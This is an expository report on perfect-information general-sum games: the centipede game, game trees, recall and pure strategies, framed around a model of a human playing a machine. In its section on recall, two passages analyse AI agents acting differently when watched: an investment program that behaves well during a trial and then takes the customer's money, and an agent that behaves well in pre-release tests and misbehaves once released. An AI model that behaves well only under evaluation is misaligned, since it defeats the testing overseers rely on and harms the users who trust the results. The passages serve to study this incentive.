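# Two-Person General-Sum Games with Perfect Information: Strategies, Payoffs and the Model of a Human Facing a Machine

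## What these games are and why they are used for people and machines

A two-person general-sum game with perfect information is a mathematical model of two parties who take turns acting, see everything the other has done, and each receive a payoff that depends on both parties' choices. "General-sum" means that the two payoffs can be related in any way, so one player's gain may be the other's loss, but both may also gain or both may lose. The model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Economists apply it to bargaining and to firms that choose their output one after another. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Ismail (2022) made one player a human and the other a machine, and asked what would stop the machine from being superhuman in all such games.

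In a game with perfect information, each player knows every earlier move when choosing their own. Poker lacks perfect information because players hold hidden cards, and rock-paper-scissors lacks it because both players move at once. The games in this report also end after a limited number of moves and involve no chance, so only the players' choices affect the result.

### Chess and an exchange of favours

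In chess, the players take turns and both can see the whole board. Their payoffs are also strictly opposed. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero, so game theorists call chess a zero-sum game. No result in chess is better for both players than another.

Suppose Ann can fix her neighbour Bob's fence, which lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3. Bob then decides whether to return the favour on the same terms. If Ann does nothing, both get 0. If she helps and he does not, she gets −1 and he gets 3. If both help, each gets 2. Both prefer two favours to none, so they have a common interest. But they also have a conflict, because once Ann has helped, Bob gets 3 by doing nothing and only 2 by returning the favour. Ann knows this when she decides whether to help. General-sum games include zero-sum games as a special case, but most of the others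 are like this one, in that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

### A centipede game with four decisions

Several such favours in a row make a centipede game. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981, as an aside in an article about predatory pricing, and Ken Binmore later named it after the centipede because its diagram looks like one. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) gives a version whose payoffs grow by a fixed pattern, and Ismail used the same pattern in his papers on machines. The rest of this report uses the version with four decisions as its main example.

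The game's diagram is a horizontal line with four nodes, each with a short leg hanging down. Play starts at node 1, on the left. The first mover decides at nodes 1 and 3, and the second mover decides at nodes 2 and 4. At each node, the player can stop, which takes play down the leg and ends the game, or continue along the line to the next node. The line ends after node 4, so continuing there also ends the game.

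| How play ends | First mover's payoff | Second mover's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover stops at node 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second mover stops at node 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First mover stops at node 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Second mover stops at node 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Going down one row always takes 1 from the player who chose to continue and gives 3 to the other, which adds 2 to the total. Ann fixing Bob's fence had the same effect on their payoffs, so the game is four favours offered in turn, with a starting endowment of (2,1). Payoff pairs always list the first mover's number first.

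The example is famous because people do not play it as theory predicts. At node 4 the second mover gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so a player who wants the higher payoff stops. A first mover who foresees this does better to stop at node 3. The same reasoning applies at each earlier node, so the game ends at node 1 with payoffs of (2,1) and most of the possible gains unrealized. Ismail notes in a survey of the evidence that experimental subjects overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity in games like this, where the total payoff grows as play continues.

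### The mathematics needed

Four ideas are enough to follow the formal model.

A function is a rule that assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. Mathematicians write *f*: *A* → *B* for a function from set *A* to set *B*. For example, one function maps each of the four nodes to the player who moves there, so nodes 1 and 3 map to the first mover and nodes 2 and 4 map to the second. Different inputs may share an output, as nodes 1 and 3 do. Each payoff column in the table is also a function, from the five endings to numbers.

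The product of two sets, written with the sign ×, is the set of all pairs that take one member from each. The first mover chooses from {stop, continue} at both node 1 and node 3, so the product of these two sets of choices has 2 × 2 = 4 members: (stop, stop), (stop, continue), (continue, stop) and (continue, continue). The number of combinations grows fast because each new node multiplies it by the number of choices there. A player with two choices at each of ten nodes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a player with three choices at each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

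A probability distribution assigns each possible result a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Suppose that, out of many centipede games, a quarter end at node 2, half at node 3 and a quarter at node 4. These shares form a distribution over the five possible endings, with probability 0 for the other two.

An expected payoff is the average of the payoffs, each weighted by its probability. With the distribution just given, the first mover's expected payoff is

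0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3,

and the second mover's is

0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.

Players can also use expected payoffs to choose a move. At node 3, the first mover can stop and get 4 for certain, or continue and get 3 if the second mover stops at node 4 and 6 otherwise. If the second mover stops with probability *p*, continuing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*, which exceeds 4 exactly when *p* is below two thirds. The first mover should therefore continue at *p* = 0.5, where continuing is worth 4.5, but stop at *p* = 0.8, where continuing is worth only 3.6.

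This arithmetic makes sense only because payoffs in game theory measure how much a player wants each result, risk included, on a scale built so that the player always prefers the option with the higher expected value. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with working out when a person's preferences allow such a scale. If the payoffs were dollars, a cautious person might reasonably take a sure 4 over a coin flip between 3 and 6. Because payoffs measure how much a player wants each result, they already include any kindness or spite. A second mover who would feel bad about stopping at node 4 is playing a game with a different payoff in that row.

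### Where the model comes from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved what historians generally regard as the first theorem of game theory in a short 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that most textbooks misreport it. Zermelo wanted to define the value of a chess position in a "mathematically-objective manner", without appeal to a "perfect player". He defined a position as winning for White if there is a set of continuations that all end in a white win within some fixed number of moves, and that includes an answer to every reply Black could make. If no such set exists, White may still have a set of continuations that avoids loss forever. If White has neither, Black can force a win.

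Zermelo cared more about how long a forced win can take. He claimed it never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. In a longer win some position would come up twice, and White could have played the first time as he did the second. Dénes König pointed out in 1927 that this assumes Black would also play the same way each time, and László Kalmár closed the gap in the argument a year or two later. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Zermelo did not work back from the final positions, although textbooks often say he solved chess in principle that way. The first proof by that method seems to date from 1944.

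Unlike these three men, von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), asked how a player should behave to do well. His minimax theorem covers two-person zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many plans and may choose among them at random. Every such game has a value, meaning that one player can guarantee at least that much on average and the other can prevent anything more. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, widened the subject into a theory of economic and social organisation. Writers disagree about which of the two works founded the field. According to *A Beautiful Math* (2006), a popular history, most accounts credit the paper, but Selten (2001), in *Die konzeptionellen Grundlagen der Spieltheorie einst und jetzt*, credited the book.

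The present model took shape over the following two decades. In 1950 John Nash defined equilibrium for games with any payoffs, whether or not the players' interests are opposed. Osborne credits the description of a game as a sequence of moves to the 1944 book and to papers by Harold Kuhn from 1950 and 1953. Kuhn's tree also allows hidden moves, so perfect information is a simple case of it. In 1965, in an article about competing firms whose customers react slowly to prices, Reinhard Selten added the condition that a player's plan must make sense at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The analysis of a centipede game depends on Zermelo's open moves, Nash's unrestricted payoffs and Selten's condition on plans.

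### A human and a machine as the two players

Programs have a long record in games with winners and losers. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (Ismail, 2022), a later version of the same paper under a new title, lists the landmarks. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon of 1992 taught itself backgammon and became better than the average human player, though not the best ones. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional at Go, and its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented a superhuman program for six-player poker. Unlike the other games, this one has hidden cards and more than two players, but every chip a player wins is still one that another player loses. "Superhuman" is easy to define in all these cases because the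 results of enough games show who is better.

The centipede game has no such result. A first mover who wants to finish ahead of the second can guarantee a one-point lead by stopping at node 1, and no ending gives them a bigger one. But the payoff there is 2, and the first mover would receive more at node 3, at the end of the line, and even at node 4, where they finish three points behind. So in this game, unlike in chess, finishing ahead is a different aim from getting a high payoff.

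The standard method for zero-sum games, picking the move with the best worst case, also gives a poor result in the centipede game. A chess program can use it safely because the opponent is trying to bring the worst case about. A first mover who uses it in the centipede game stops at once, because 2 is the most that player can guarantee. The players then miss three endings that both would have preferred. Ismail (2020) had already objected in *One for all, all for one* that worst-case reasoning is extremely pessimistic and predicts behaviour badly in the non-zero-sum situations that make up most of economic and social life.

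From this Ismail drew a conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across all domains rather than in one game or task. In the journal version of *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, Ismail (2024) argues that an AI should count as "general" only if it achieves superhuman performance in general-sum games as well as zero-sum ones. The argument makes a good case for testing AI on general-sum games, since a system that plays perfect chess but fails at every negotiation has an obvious gap in its abilities. The case for requiring superhuman performance is weaker, because "general" doesn't usually imply it. A system could handle every kind of interaction competently without being better than people at any of them.

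King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), a news item on Ismail's paper, reports his view that AI systems had so far achieved superhuman performance only in zero-sum games such as chess and backgammon. A year later, King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (2025) quoted him as saying that people are naturally good at finding mutually beneficial outcomes and that "current AI" struggles to find them. These remarks describe the systems of 2024 and early 2025 and should not replace a test of later ones. The second item also stretches the term "zero-sum" to cover translation and coding, although nobody loses when a program translates a letter well. Those tasks share a fairly clear standard of success with chess, but that does not make their payoffs opposed.

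In Ismail's model the human player is H and the machine player is M, and either may move first. His main result is that M cannot be superhuman in every game of this type if H is rational and can consult M's strategy, and M cannot predict H. A two-player game with nothing hidden is a very simplified model of how people deal with AI systems, and Ismail lists the absence of other humans and machines as a limitation. This does little harm to his argument, because one game in which a machine falls short, however simple, is enough to refute the claim that it could be superhuman in *all* games. However, a machine that did well in every two-person game with open moves might still do badly in games with hidden information or more players.

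## The game tree: who moves, what they can do and what they know

Ismail writes each game he studies as a list of five items, *G* = (*N*, *X*, *I*, *u*, *S*). This is the standard definition apart from a few details, so it also describes the model in general.

### The five parts of a game

*N* is the set of players, {1, 2}. Player 1 is the first mover in the centipede game, whether that is H or M.

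*X* is the game tree, a set of nodes with edges between them. The root *x*₀ has no edge leading into it, and every other node has exactly one, so only one route leads from the root to each node. The game ends when it reaches a terminal node, which has no edge leading out, and *Z* is the set of terminal nodes. Ismail requires the tree to be finite, so play always ends.

*I* is the player function, which says whose move it is at each node where the game is still going. In symbols, *I*: *X* \ *Z* → *N*, where *X* \ *Z* means the nodes of *X* that are not in *Z*. (The notation table in Ismail's version of November 2023 has *I*: *X* → *N*. This looks like a slip, since nobody moves at a terminal node and the text of the same paper leaves those nodes out.)

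The list has no separate letter for actions because the tree already contains them. Each edge leading out of a node is an action available to the player who moves there. Ismail writes *A*ᵢ(*x*) for the set of actions available to player *i* at node *x*.

The last two items are the payoffs *u* and the set *S* of strategy profiles, which are pairs with one strategy for each player. Ismail defines payoffs on these pairs. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, use the more common definition, which gives each player a payoff at each terminal node. The two definitions agree because a pair of strategies determines the probability of reaching each terminal node, and those probabilities and the payoffs at the nodes determine the expected payoffs. *S* follows from the tree and the player function. The players, the tree, the player function and the payoffs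 at the terminal nodes are therefore enough to describe a game.

| Part | Meaning | In the four-node centipede game |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Players | {1, 2} |
| *X* | All nodes | Nine: decision nodes 1 to 4 and terminal nodes *z*₁ to *z*₅ |
| *x*₀ | Root | Node 1 |
| *Z* | Terminal nodes | *z*₁ to *z*₄ follow a stop at nodes 1 to 4; *z*₅ follows continuing at node 4 |
| *I* | Player function | *I*(1) = *I*(3) = 1 and *I*(2) = *I*(4) = 2 |
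| *A*ᵢ(*x*) | Action sets | {stop, continue} at each of the four decision nodes |
| *u* | Payoffs at the endings | *z*₁: (2,1), *z*₂: (1,4), *z*₃: (4,3), *z*₄: (3,6), *z*₅: (6,5) |
| *S* | Strategy profiles | One complete plan for each player, with or without randomisation |

The first mover has two possible moves at node 1 and two at node 3, but the same two names are used at both nodes. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) avoid this repetition by requiring different names at different decision points, such as stop₁ and stop₃. Ismail's version works without that rule because a strategy always specifies which action the player takes at each node.

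### The same game as a list of histories

Many authors define a game without mentioning nodes at all. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, start from histories, which are sequences of actions. With S for stop and C for continue, the centipede game has nine:

∅, S, C, CS, CC, CCS, CCC, CCCS, CCCC.

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty sequence, before anyone has moved. A set of histories must contain ∅, and if it contains a longer sequence, it must also contain that sequence without its last action. A history is terminal if no action can follow it. The actions available after a history are the ones that extend it to another history in the set. After CC, they are S and C, because CCS and CCC are both on the list. A second function assigns the player who moves after each history that is not terminal.

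Each node in a tree becomes a history, which lists the actions along the route from the root to that node. Node 3 of the centipede game becomes CC, for instance, and the ending *z*₄ becomes CCCS. Each node gets exactly one sequence because only one route leads to it, and no two nodes get the same sequence, provided that the actions at any single node have different names. Dropping the last action gives the sequence of the node one step back, so the set of sequences meets the condition above. In the other direction, each history becomes a node, with an edge to every history that extends it by one action. The player function and the payoffs carry over unchanged. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore calls the two definitions isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names. He considers histories the cleaner foundation and nodes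 closer to what a computer program stores.

A node therefore stands for the whole history of the game, and two nodes can differ even when the position on the board is the same. In chess, White can advance the king's pawn and then develop a knight, or make the same moves in the opposite order. With matching replies from Black, both orders lead to the same position, but the tree has a separate node for each. The difference can affect the result, because a player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and you can't tell from the board alone how many times it has occurred.

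Whether chess fits the definition also depends on the repetition rule. Chess has finitely many positions, but without a limit on repetition two players could move their pieces back and forth for ever, and the tree would be infinite. Since 2014 the international rules have ended the game automatically when a position occurs for the fifth time. This limits the number of moves, so the tree is finite, although far too large to draw.

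Kim, Fang and Sandholm (2026) faced the same distinction in *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, where they hid a statistical signature in the moves of chess engines to help catch cheats. Their program randomly splits the available moves into a favoured and an unfavoured list, using some input to fix the split. If that input were the last move, a cheat could enter a different sequence of moves leading to the same board and get good advice without the signature. They therefore used what the player observes as the input.

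### Three things a player may or may not know

Game theorists describe what players know by grouping nodes into information sets, each containing decision nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The player must have the same actions available at every node in the set, since otherwise the player could tell nodes apart by their actions.

A game has perfect information if every information set contains just one node, so that whoever moves knows where they are in the tree. Rock-paper-scissors does not have perfect information. Its tree can show player 1 choosing first, as long as player 2's three nodes form one information set, which means that player 2 doesn't know what player 1 chose. The order of the two choices in the tree then makes no difference. If the three nodes were in separate information sets, player 2 would see player 1's choice and could always win. Games with simultaneous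 moves need an information set with more than one node, so none of them belongs to the class that Ismail studies.

Perfect recall means players never forget what they knew or did. Piccione and Rubinstein define a player's experience at a node as the list of information sets the player has met on the way there and the actions taken at them. A game has perfect recall if players have the same experience at any two nodes in the same information set. Rock-paper-scissors has perfect recall because player 2 has not moved before reaching any of the three nodes. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give an example without perfect recall, a penalty kick with a forgetful shooter. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, but by then she has forgotten her first choice. She scores only if her two choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the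 other way.

Complete information means that both players know the tree and each other's payoffs. Suppose a child plays chess against a parent who may be trying to lose. The child sees and remembers every move but doesn't know how the parent ranks the results.

Ismail specifies both perfect information and perfect recall, although the first implies the second. Perfect recall requires a player to have had the same past experience at every node in an information set. With perfect information, each set contains only one node, so this condition holds automatically. The converse is false, since rock-paper-scissors has perfect recall but not perfect information. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a lone player's best expected payoff is 2/3 with imperfect recall, 3/2 with perfect recall, and 2 with perfect information, which also reveals the result of a chance event.

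### Dice and unknown aims

In backgammon, both players see the board and the dice, so nothing is hidden. Ismail uses a backgammon championship to illustrate how many games it takes to find the better player, but his player function takes only the values 1 and 2, so no node in his trees can represent a dice roll. The usual solution is to add chance as an extra player whose actions have fixed probabilities. Kim and colleagues do this in their definition and still call the result a game with perfect information, because every player sees the outcome of each chance move. Omitting chance does not weaken Ismail's main result, because adding games with dice would not remove the one game he needs.

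Incomplete information needs a bigger change. John Harsanyi's standard method treats the unknown payoffs as the result of a chance move at the start of the game that only one player sees. Suppose that the second mover in the centipede game may be someone who enjoys returning a favour and so gets 7 instead of 5 if nobody stops. The first mover thinks this has probability *q*. The new tree starts with a chance node, followed by two copies of the centipede game, one for each type of second mover, so it has 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 nodes. The first mover can't tell the copies apart, so the two copies of node 1 form one information set and the two copies of node 3 form another.

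At node 4 a kind second mover continues and a selfish one stops. By the earlier calculation for node 3, the first mover should continue there if the chance of a stop at node 4 is below two thirds, which here means that *q* is above one third. Knowing this, both kinds of second mover continue at node 2, where stopping would give them only 4. So a bit more than a one-in-three chance of kindness is enough to get both players to node 4, whereas a careful first mover would stop at once if the second mover were known to be selfish. Harsanyi's method gives both players full knowledge of the tree and the payoffs, but it adds a hidden move, so the game no longer has perfect information.

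Complete information is a strong assumption when a person faces a machine, because the person may not know the machine's aims. Ismail includes both players' payoffs in *G*, and M receives *G* as its input. His argument doesn't require H to know M's payoffs, because a player who can read the other's strategy needs only their own payoffs to work out the best reply.

### Whether a machine remembers

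Tewolde and colleagues argue that perfect recall is no easier to assume for machines than for people, because engineers often have good reasons to make a program forget. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker dropped unimportant details of the past so that they could analyse the present more finely. Privacy can also require forgetting, as when a driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store anything about that person. Forgetting by design follows known rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting.

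A program can lack perfect recall even if nobody designed it to forget. If several copies of it act in different places without communicating, each copy is like a single player who has forgotten what the other copies know. Gimbert and colleagues give an example with a team of two people, Alice and Bob. Someone rolls a three-sided die marked 0, 1 and 2, and Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails without seeing the die or each other's choice. They win on an even number if their choices match, and on an odd number if they differ. Their best strategy is to agree beforehand to match, which wins two times out of three. One person who saw the die and made both choices would always win.

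Whether M has perfect recall therefore depends on what it receives as well as what it stores. A program that starts afresh at every move still satisfies the definition if it receives the full list of earlier moves each time. In the centipede game, the number of the current node is enough. The program fails the definition if it learns only that it must now stop or continue. Ismail compares H and M over a contest in which they play the same game many times and swap roles. A machine that loses its memory after each round may have perfect information within every round but lack perfect recall over the whole contest.

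### The absent-minded driver

A player is absent-minded if they can't tell whether they have already faced the current decision. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this with a man in a bar who is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, the second leads home, worth 4, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. At an intersection he can't tell whether it is the first or the second, so both nodes belong to one information set and his plan has to treat them alike. Always exiting gives him 0 and never exiting gives him 1, so he decides never to exit.

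When he reaches an intersection, he reconsiders. His plan takes him past both intersections, so he is equally likely to be at either, and exiting now has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He now wants to abandon the plan, although his preferences have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

Randomising helps him. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his expected payoff from the bar is

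4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The best choice is *p* = 2/3, so he leaves at each exit he reaches with probability 1/3 and expects 4/3. If he could remember passing the first exit, he would not need to randomize, since he could drive past it, take the second and get 4.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in the conflict between the plan and the second thoughts. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not contradict each other. On their view, a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there, and has to take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he randomises, continuing with probability *p* = 2/3. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the one in front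 of him is the first with probability 3/5. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so its expected value is also 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and he has no reason to change his plan, which supports their view.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer their critics and count four replies that reach the same one-in-three rule in different ways. They are not persuaded that this settles the matter. If the driver believes that his current decision will also apply at the next intersection, the only plan he will stick to is exiting with probability 5/9. They also doubt that a driver can always randomise, and if he can't, the original conflict remains. The second objection matters little for a machine, because programs can easily generate random numbers. The first is more serious, because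 when a program runs the same code at both intersections, there is some reason to treat its choice as applying to both.

One of the four replies, by Itzhak Gilboa, treats the driver as two separate people who are equally likely to arrive first. If one always exits and the other always continues, they end up at home half the time and in the disastrous area the other half, for an average payoff of 2. A single absent-minded driver can't achieve that average, but two copies of a program could if someone gave them different instructions.

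### What forgetting costs, and when it helps

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. For the driver this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. Across games, the ratio has no upper limit. In one of their games, a player must choose left several times and then right the same number of times, and loses everything after any mistake. With four rounds, a player with a memory always wins, while a player whose memory resets after each choice can do no better than toss a coin every time, and wins one game in 16.

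Forgetting can lower a lone player's payoff only if they are absent-minded or the game involves chance. Otherwise they can choose the right action for every information set in advance, and need no memory to carry out the plan. Better memory never lowers a lone player's best achievable payoff, because they can ignore what they remember.

Berker and colleagues describe an investment program, Bobble, that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial before it handles her money. If Alice declines the trial, Bobble gets 0 and she gets a small amount ε. If she accepts and Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends, and Bobble gets 0 and she gets 2ε. If Bobble behaves well both during the trial and when handling her money, it gets 2 and she gets 1. If it behaves well in the trial but then takes her money, it gets 3 and she gets 0.

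Suppose Bobble cannot tell the trial from the real thing and behaves well with probability *p* each time. If Alice accepts, Bobble's expected payoff is 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*². This increases up to *p* = 1, so Bobble always behaves well and Alice can safely accept. Bobble gets 2 and Alice gets 1. If Bobble has perfect recall, it does best by behaving well in the trial and cheating afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away, so Bobble gets 0 and Alice gets ε, which leaves both worse off than when Bobble could not remember the trial.

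The centipede game can work the same way. Let M move first without being able to tell node 1 from node 3, and suppose H plans to continue at node 2 and stop at node 4. If M continues with probability *c* each time, its expected payoff is

2(1 − *c*) + 4*c*(1 − *c*) + 3*c*² = 2 + 2*c* − *c*²,

which is highest at *c* = 1. M therefore always continues, and H's plan is the best reply to that. Play ends at node 4 with payoffs of (3,6), and neither player can gain by changing their plan alone. If M could tell the nodes apart, this would be the ordinary centipede game, in which reasoning back from node 4 ends play at node 1 with payoffs of (2,1). Unlike in Alice's game, forgetting does not guarantee the better result here. If M always stops and H plans to stop at node 2, neither can gain by changing alone either.

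In both examples, forgetting helps only if the other player can verify it. If Alice is just told that Bobble has no memory of the trial, she has to consider that this may be false, because Bobble's owner would benefit from saying it whether or not it was true.

Forgetting also makes games harder to analyse. Every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Tewolde and colleagues show that the forgetful penalty kick has none if the shooter randomises separately at each decision. If either player favours one side, the other can exploit it, so both would have to choose each side equally often. But then the shooter's two choices would differ half the time, and she would do better by always choosing left. She could avoid this by tossing one coin before the game and following it at both decisions, but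 that would amount to remembering. Even for a single player, finding the best strategy is computationally hard in general. Gimbert and colleagues identify an easier type of game, in which players forget only which action they chose at an earlier decision. They show how to convert any game without absent-mindedness into this type, though the new game may be exponentially larger.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for finding good strategies on 61 problems with a single forgetful player. A commercial solver that guarantees the best possible answer finished on only 28% of them. Faster methods find only a strategy that no small change would improve. One of these, regret matching, shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. It usually beat gradient descent, which is more common.

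Tewolde and colleagues include some problems about testing AI systems before release. In a simple one, the developers run up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and stop testing if they skip one. An agent that misbehaves in a test gets 0 and is never released. A released agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If the agent can't tell a test from real use, it gets 1 by always behaving well and 2 by always misbehaving. Its best strategy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives it roughly 2.4, so the tests reduce its misbehaviour but don't eliminate it. If it could recognise a test, it would behave well there, misbehave after release and get 10. Tewolde and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015 as a precedent, in which some diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests.

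## Pure strategies and the set of all of them

The absent-minded driver had to plan the same action for both exits because he couldn't tell them apart. A player with perfect information always knows which node they are at, so they can plan a separate action for each one. A pure strategy specifies one action for every node where the player might have to move. The word "pure" means that the player doesn't choose any of these actions at random.

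### Two definitions that agree

Let *X*ᵢ be the set of nodes at which player *i* moves, and let *A*ᵢ be the set of all actions that player *i* has anywhere in the game. Ismail defines a pure strategy as a function

*s*′ᵢ: *X*ᵢ → *A*ᵢ, with *s*′ᵢ(*x*) in *A*ᵢ(*x*) at every node *x* in *X*ᵢ.

The condition after the comma is needed because an action may be available at one node but not at another. For example, a chess strategy can't include castling in a position where castling is illegal.

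He also defines the strategy space, the set of all the player's pure strategies, as a product with one factor for each of the player's nodes:

*S*′ᵢ = ∏ *A*ᵢ(*x*), over all *x* in *X*ᵢ.

A member of this product is a list of actions, while the first definition makes a strategy a function, but the two contain the same information. For the first mover in the centipede game, the function that maps node 1 to "continue" and node 3 to "stop" corresponds to the list (continue, stop). In general, once the player's nodes are in a fixed order, a function's values in that order form a list, and assigning a list's entries to the nodes in that order gives a function. Each conversion reverses the other. Each entry of the list comes from the action set of its own node, so the function assigns every node an available action.

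S stands for stop and C for continue. The strategy C.S is to continue at the player's first node and stop at their second. The dot distinguishes this strategy from CS, the history in which the first mover continues and the second mover then stops.

### What a strategy is not

An action is one move at one node, such as stopping at node 3. A course of play is the sequence of actions the players actually take, and an outcome is the ending it leads to. A pair of pure strategies, one for each player, determines both. Play starts at the root, and at each node the player whose turn it is takes the action in their strategy, until the game ends.

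Suppose the first mover's strategy is C.S. If the second mover's is S.S, the course of play is CS and the game ends at node 2 with payoffs of (1,4). If the second mover's is C.S, the course of play is CCS and the game ends at node 3 with payoffs of (4,3). Someone who watches a single game may therefore learn only part of each strategy. If the game ends at node 2, they learn that the first mover continues at node 1, but not what the first mover would have done at node 3.

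The definition does not depend on payoffs. *Sequential Games* (2026), a textbook from Bocconi University, describes a game in which a referee puts a dollar on the table before each of four moves, and the players take turns either taking all the money or leaving it. When one player takes the money, the other gets nothing, so the payoffs differ from those of the centipede game. But the tree has the same shape, and each player has the same four strategies, with "take" in place of "stop" and "leave" in place of "continue".

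### Counting strategies

A player's strategy space is the Cartesian product of the action sets at that player's nodes, so the number of pure strategies is the product of the sizes of those sets.

Suppose H goes left or right, and M sees H's choice before going left or right. H has one node and 2 strategies. M has one node after each of H's choices, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies: always go left, always go right, go the same way as H, and go the opposite way. If M could not see H's choice, it would have only the first two. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) gives a similar example in which one person proposes how to share two apples and another accepts or refuses. There are three possible proposals, so the proposer has 3 strategies and the responder has 2³ = 8. One of these is to accept any proposal that gives the responder at least one apple.

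In a binary tree, every decision node has two actions. If the tree is four moves deep and the players alternate, the first mover has five decision nodes, one at the first move and four at the third. The second mover has ten, two at the second move and eight at the fourth. The first mover therefore has 2^5 = 32 pure strategies and the second mover has 2^10 = 1,024, which is 32 times as many, although both players make two moves in every game.

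| Game | First mover's nodes | First mover's strategies | Second mover's nodes | Second mover's strategies | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H moves, M sees it and replies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Four-node centipede | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Binary tree, four moves deep | 5 | 32 | 10 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 40-node centipede | 20 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 20 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 41 |

Even simple games can have a very large number of pure strategies. In noughts and crosses, the first player has 9 possible opening moves. By that player's second turn, the game could be at any of 9 × 8 = 72 nodes, each with 7 free squares. A pure strategy specifies a move at every one of these nodes, so there are 9 × 7⁷², or about 6 × 10⁶¹, plans for the player's first two turns alone.

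### The payoff table

Each player in the centipede game has four strategies, so there are 16 strategy profiles. They form a table whose rows are the first mover's strategies and whose columns are the second mover's.

| | S.S | S.C | C.S | C.C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S.S** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **S.C** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **C.S** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| **C.C** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 6, 5 |

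Game theorists call such a table the strategic form or normal form of the game. It treats the players as choosing whole strategies at the same time, although in the game itself they take turns and see every move. This works because each strategy includes a reply to whatever the other player might do. *Sequential Games* suggests imagining that each player instructs a trustworthy agent or programs a machine, and that the agents or machines then play the game.

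The table has a lot of repetition. Half of its cells contain the result of stopping at node 1, and only one contains the result of reaching the end of the line. In the 40-node game, the table would have 2⁴⁰ cells, about 1.1 trillion, for only 41 possible endings.

Osborne and Rubinstein set an exercise on payoff tables with two strategies for each player. Such a table can come from a game with perfect information only if some row or column has the same payoffs in both cells. This is because a second mover with two strategies has a real choice at only one node. One of the first mover's actions must bypass that node, and the payoffs after that action cannot depend on the second mover. If two people secretly choose heads or tails and one of them wins when the coins match, the table has no such row or column, so it cannot come from a game with perfect information.

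### Plans for nodes that the plan rules out

The top two rows of the centipede table are identical because S.S and S.C both stop at node 1. The first mover never reaches node 3, so the action planned there can't affect the result. An everyday plan would leave that action out, but the definition of a pure strategy requires it.

The usual justification is that the other player's decision depends on it. At node 2, the second mover gets 4 by stopping. If they continue, they get 3 if the first mover stops at node 3, and at least 5 if the first mover continues there. So the second mover can't decide whether to stop at node 2 without some idea of what to expect at node 3, and the first mover can't decide whether to stop at node 1 without some idea of what to expect at node 2. The case for stopping at node 1 therefore depends on what would happen at node 3, even though play never reaches node 3 if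 the first mover stops at node 1.

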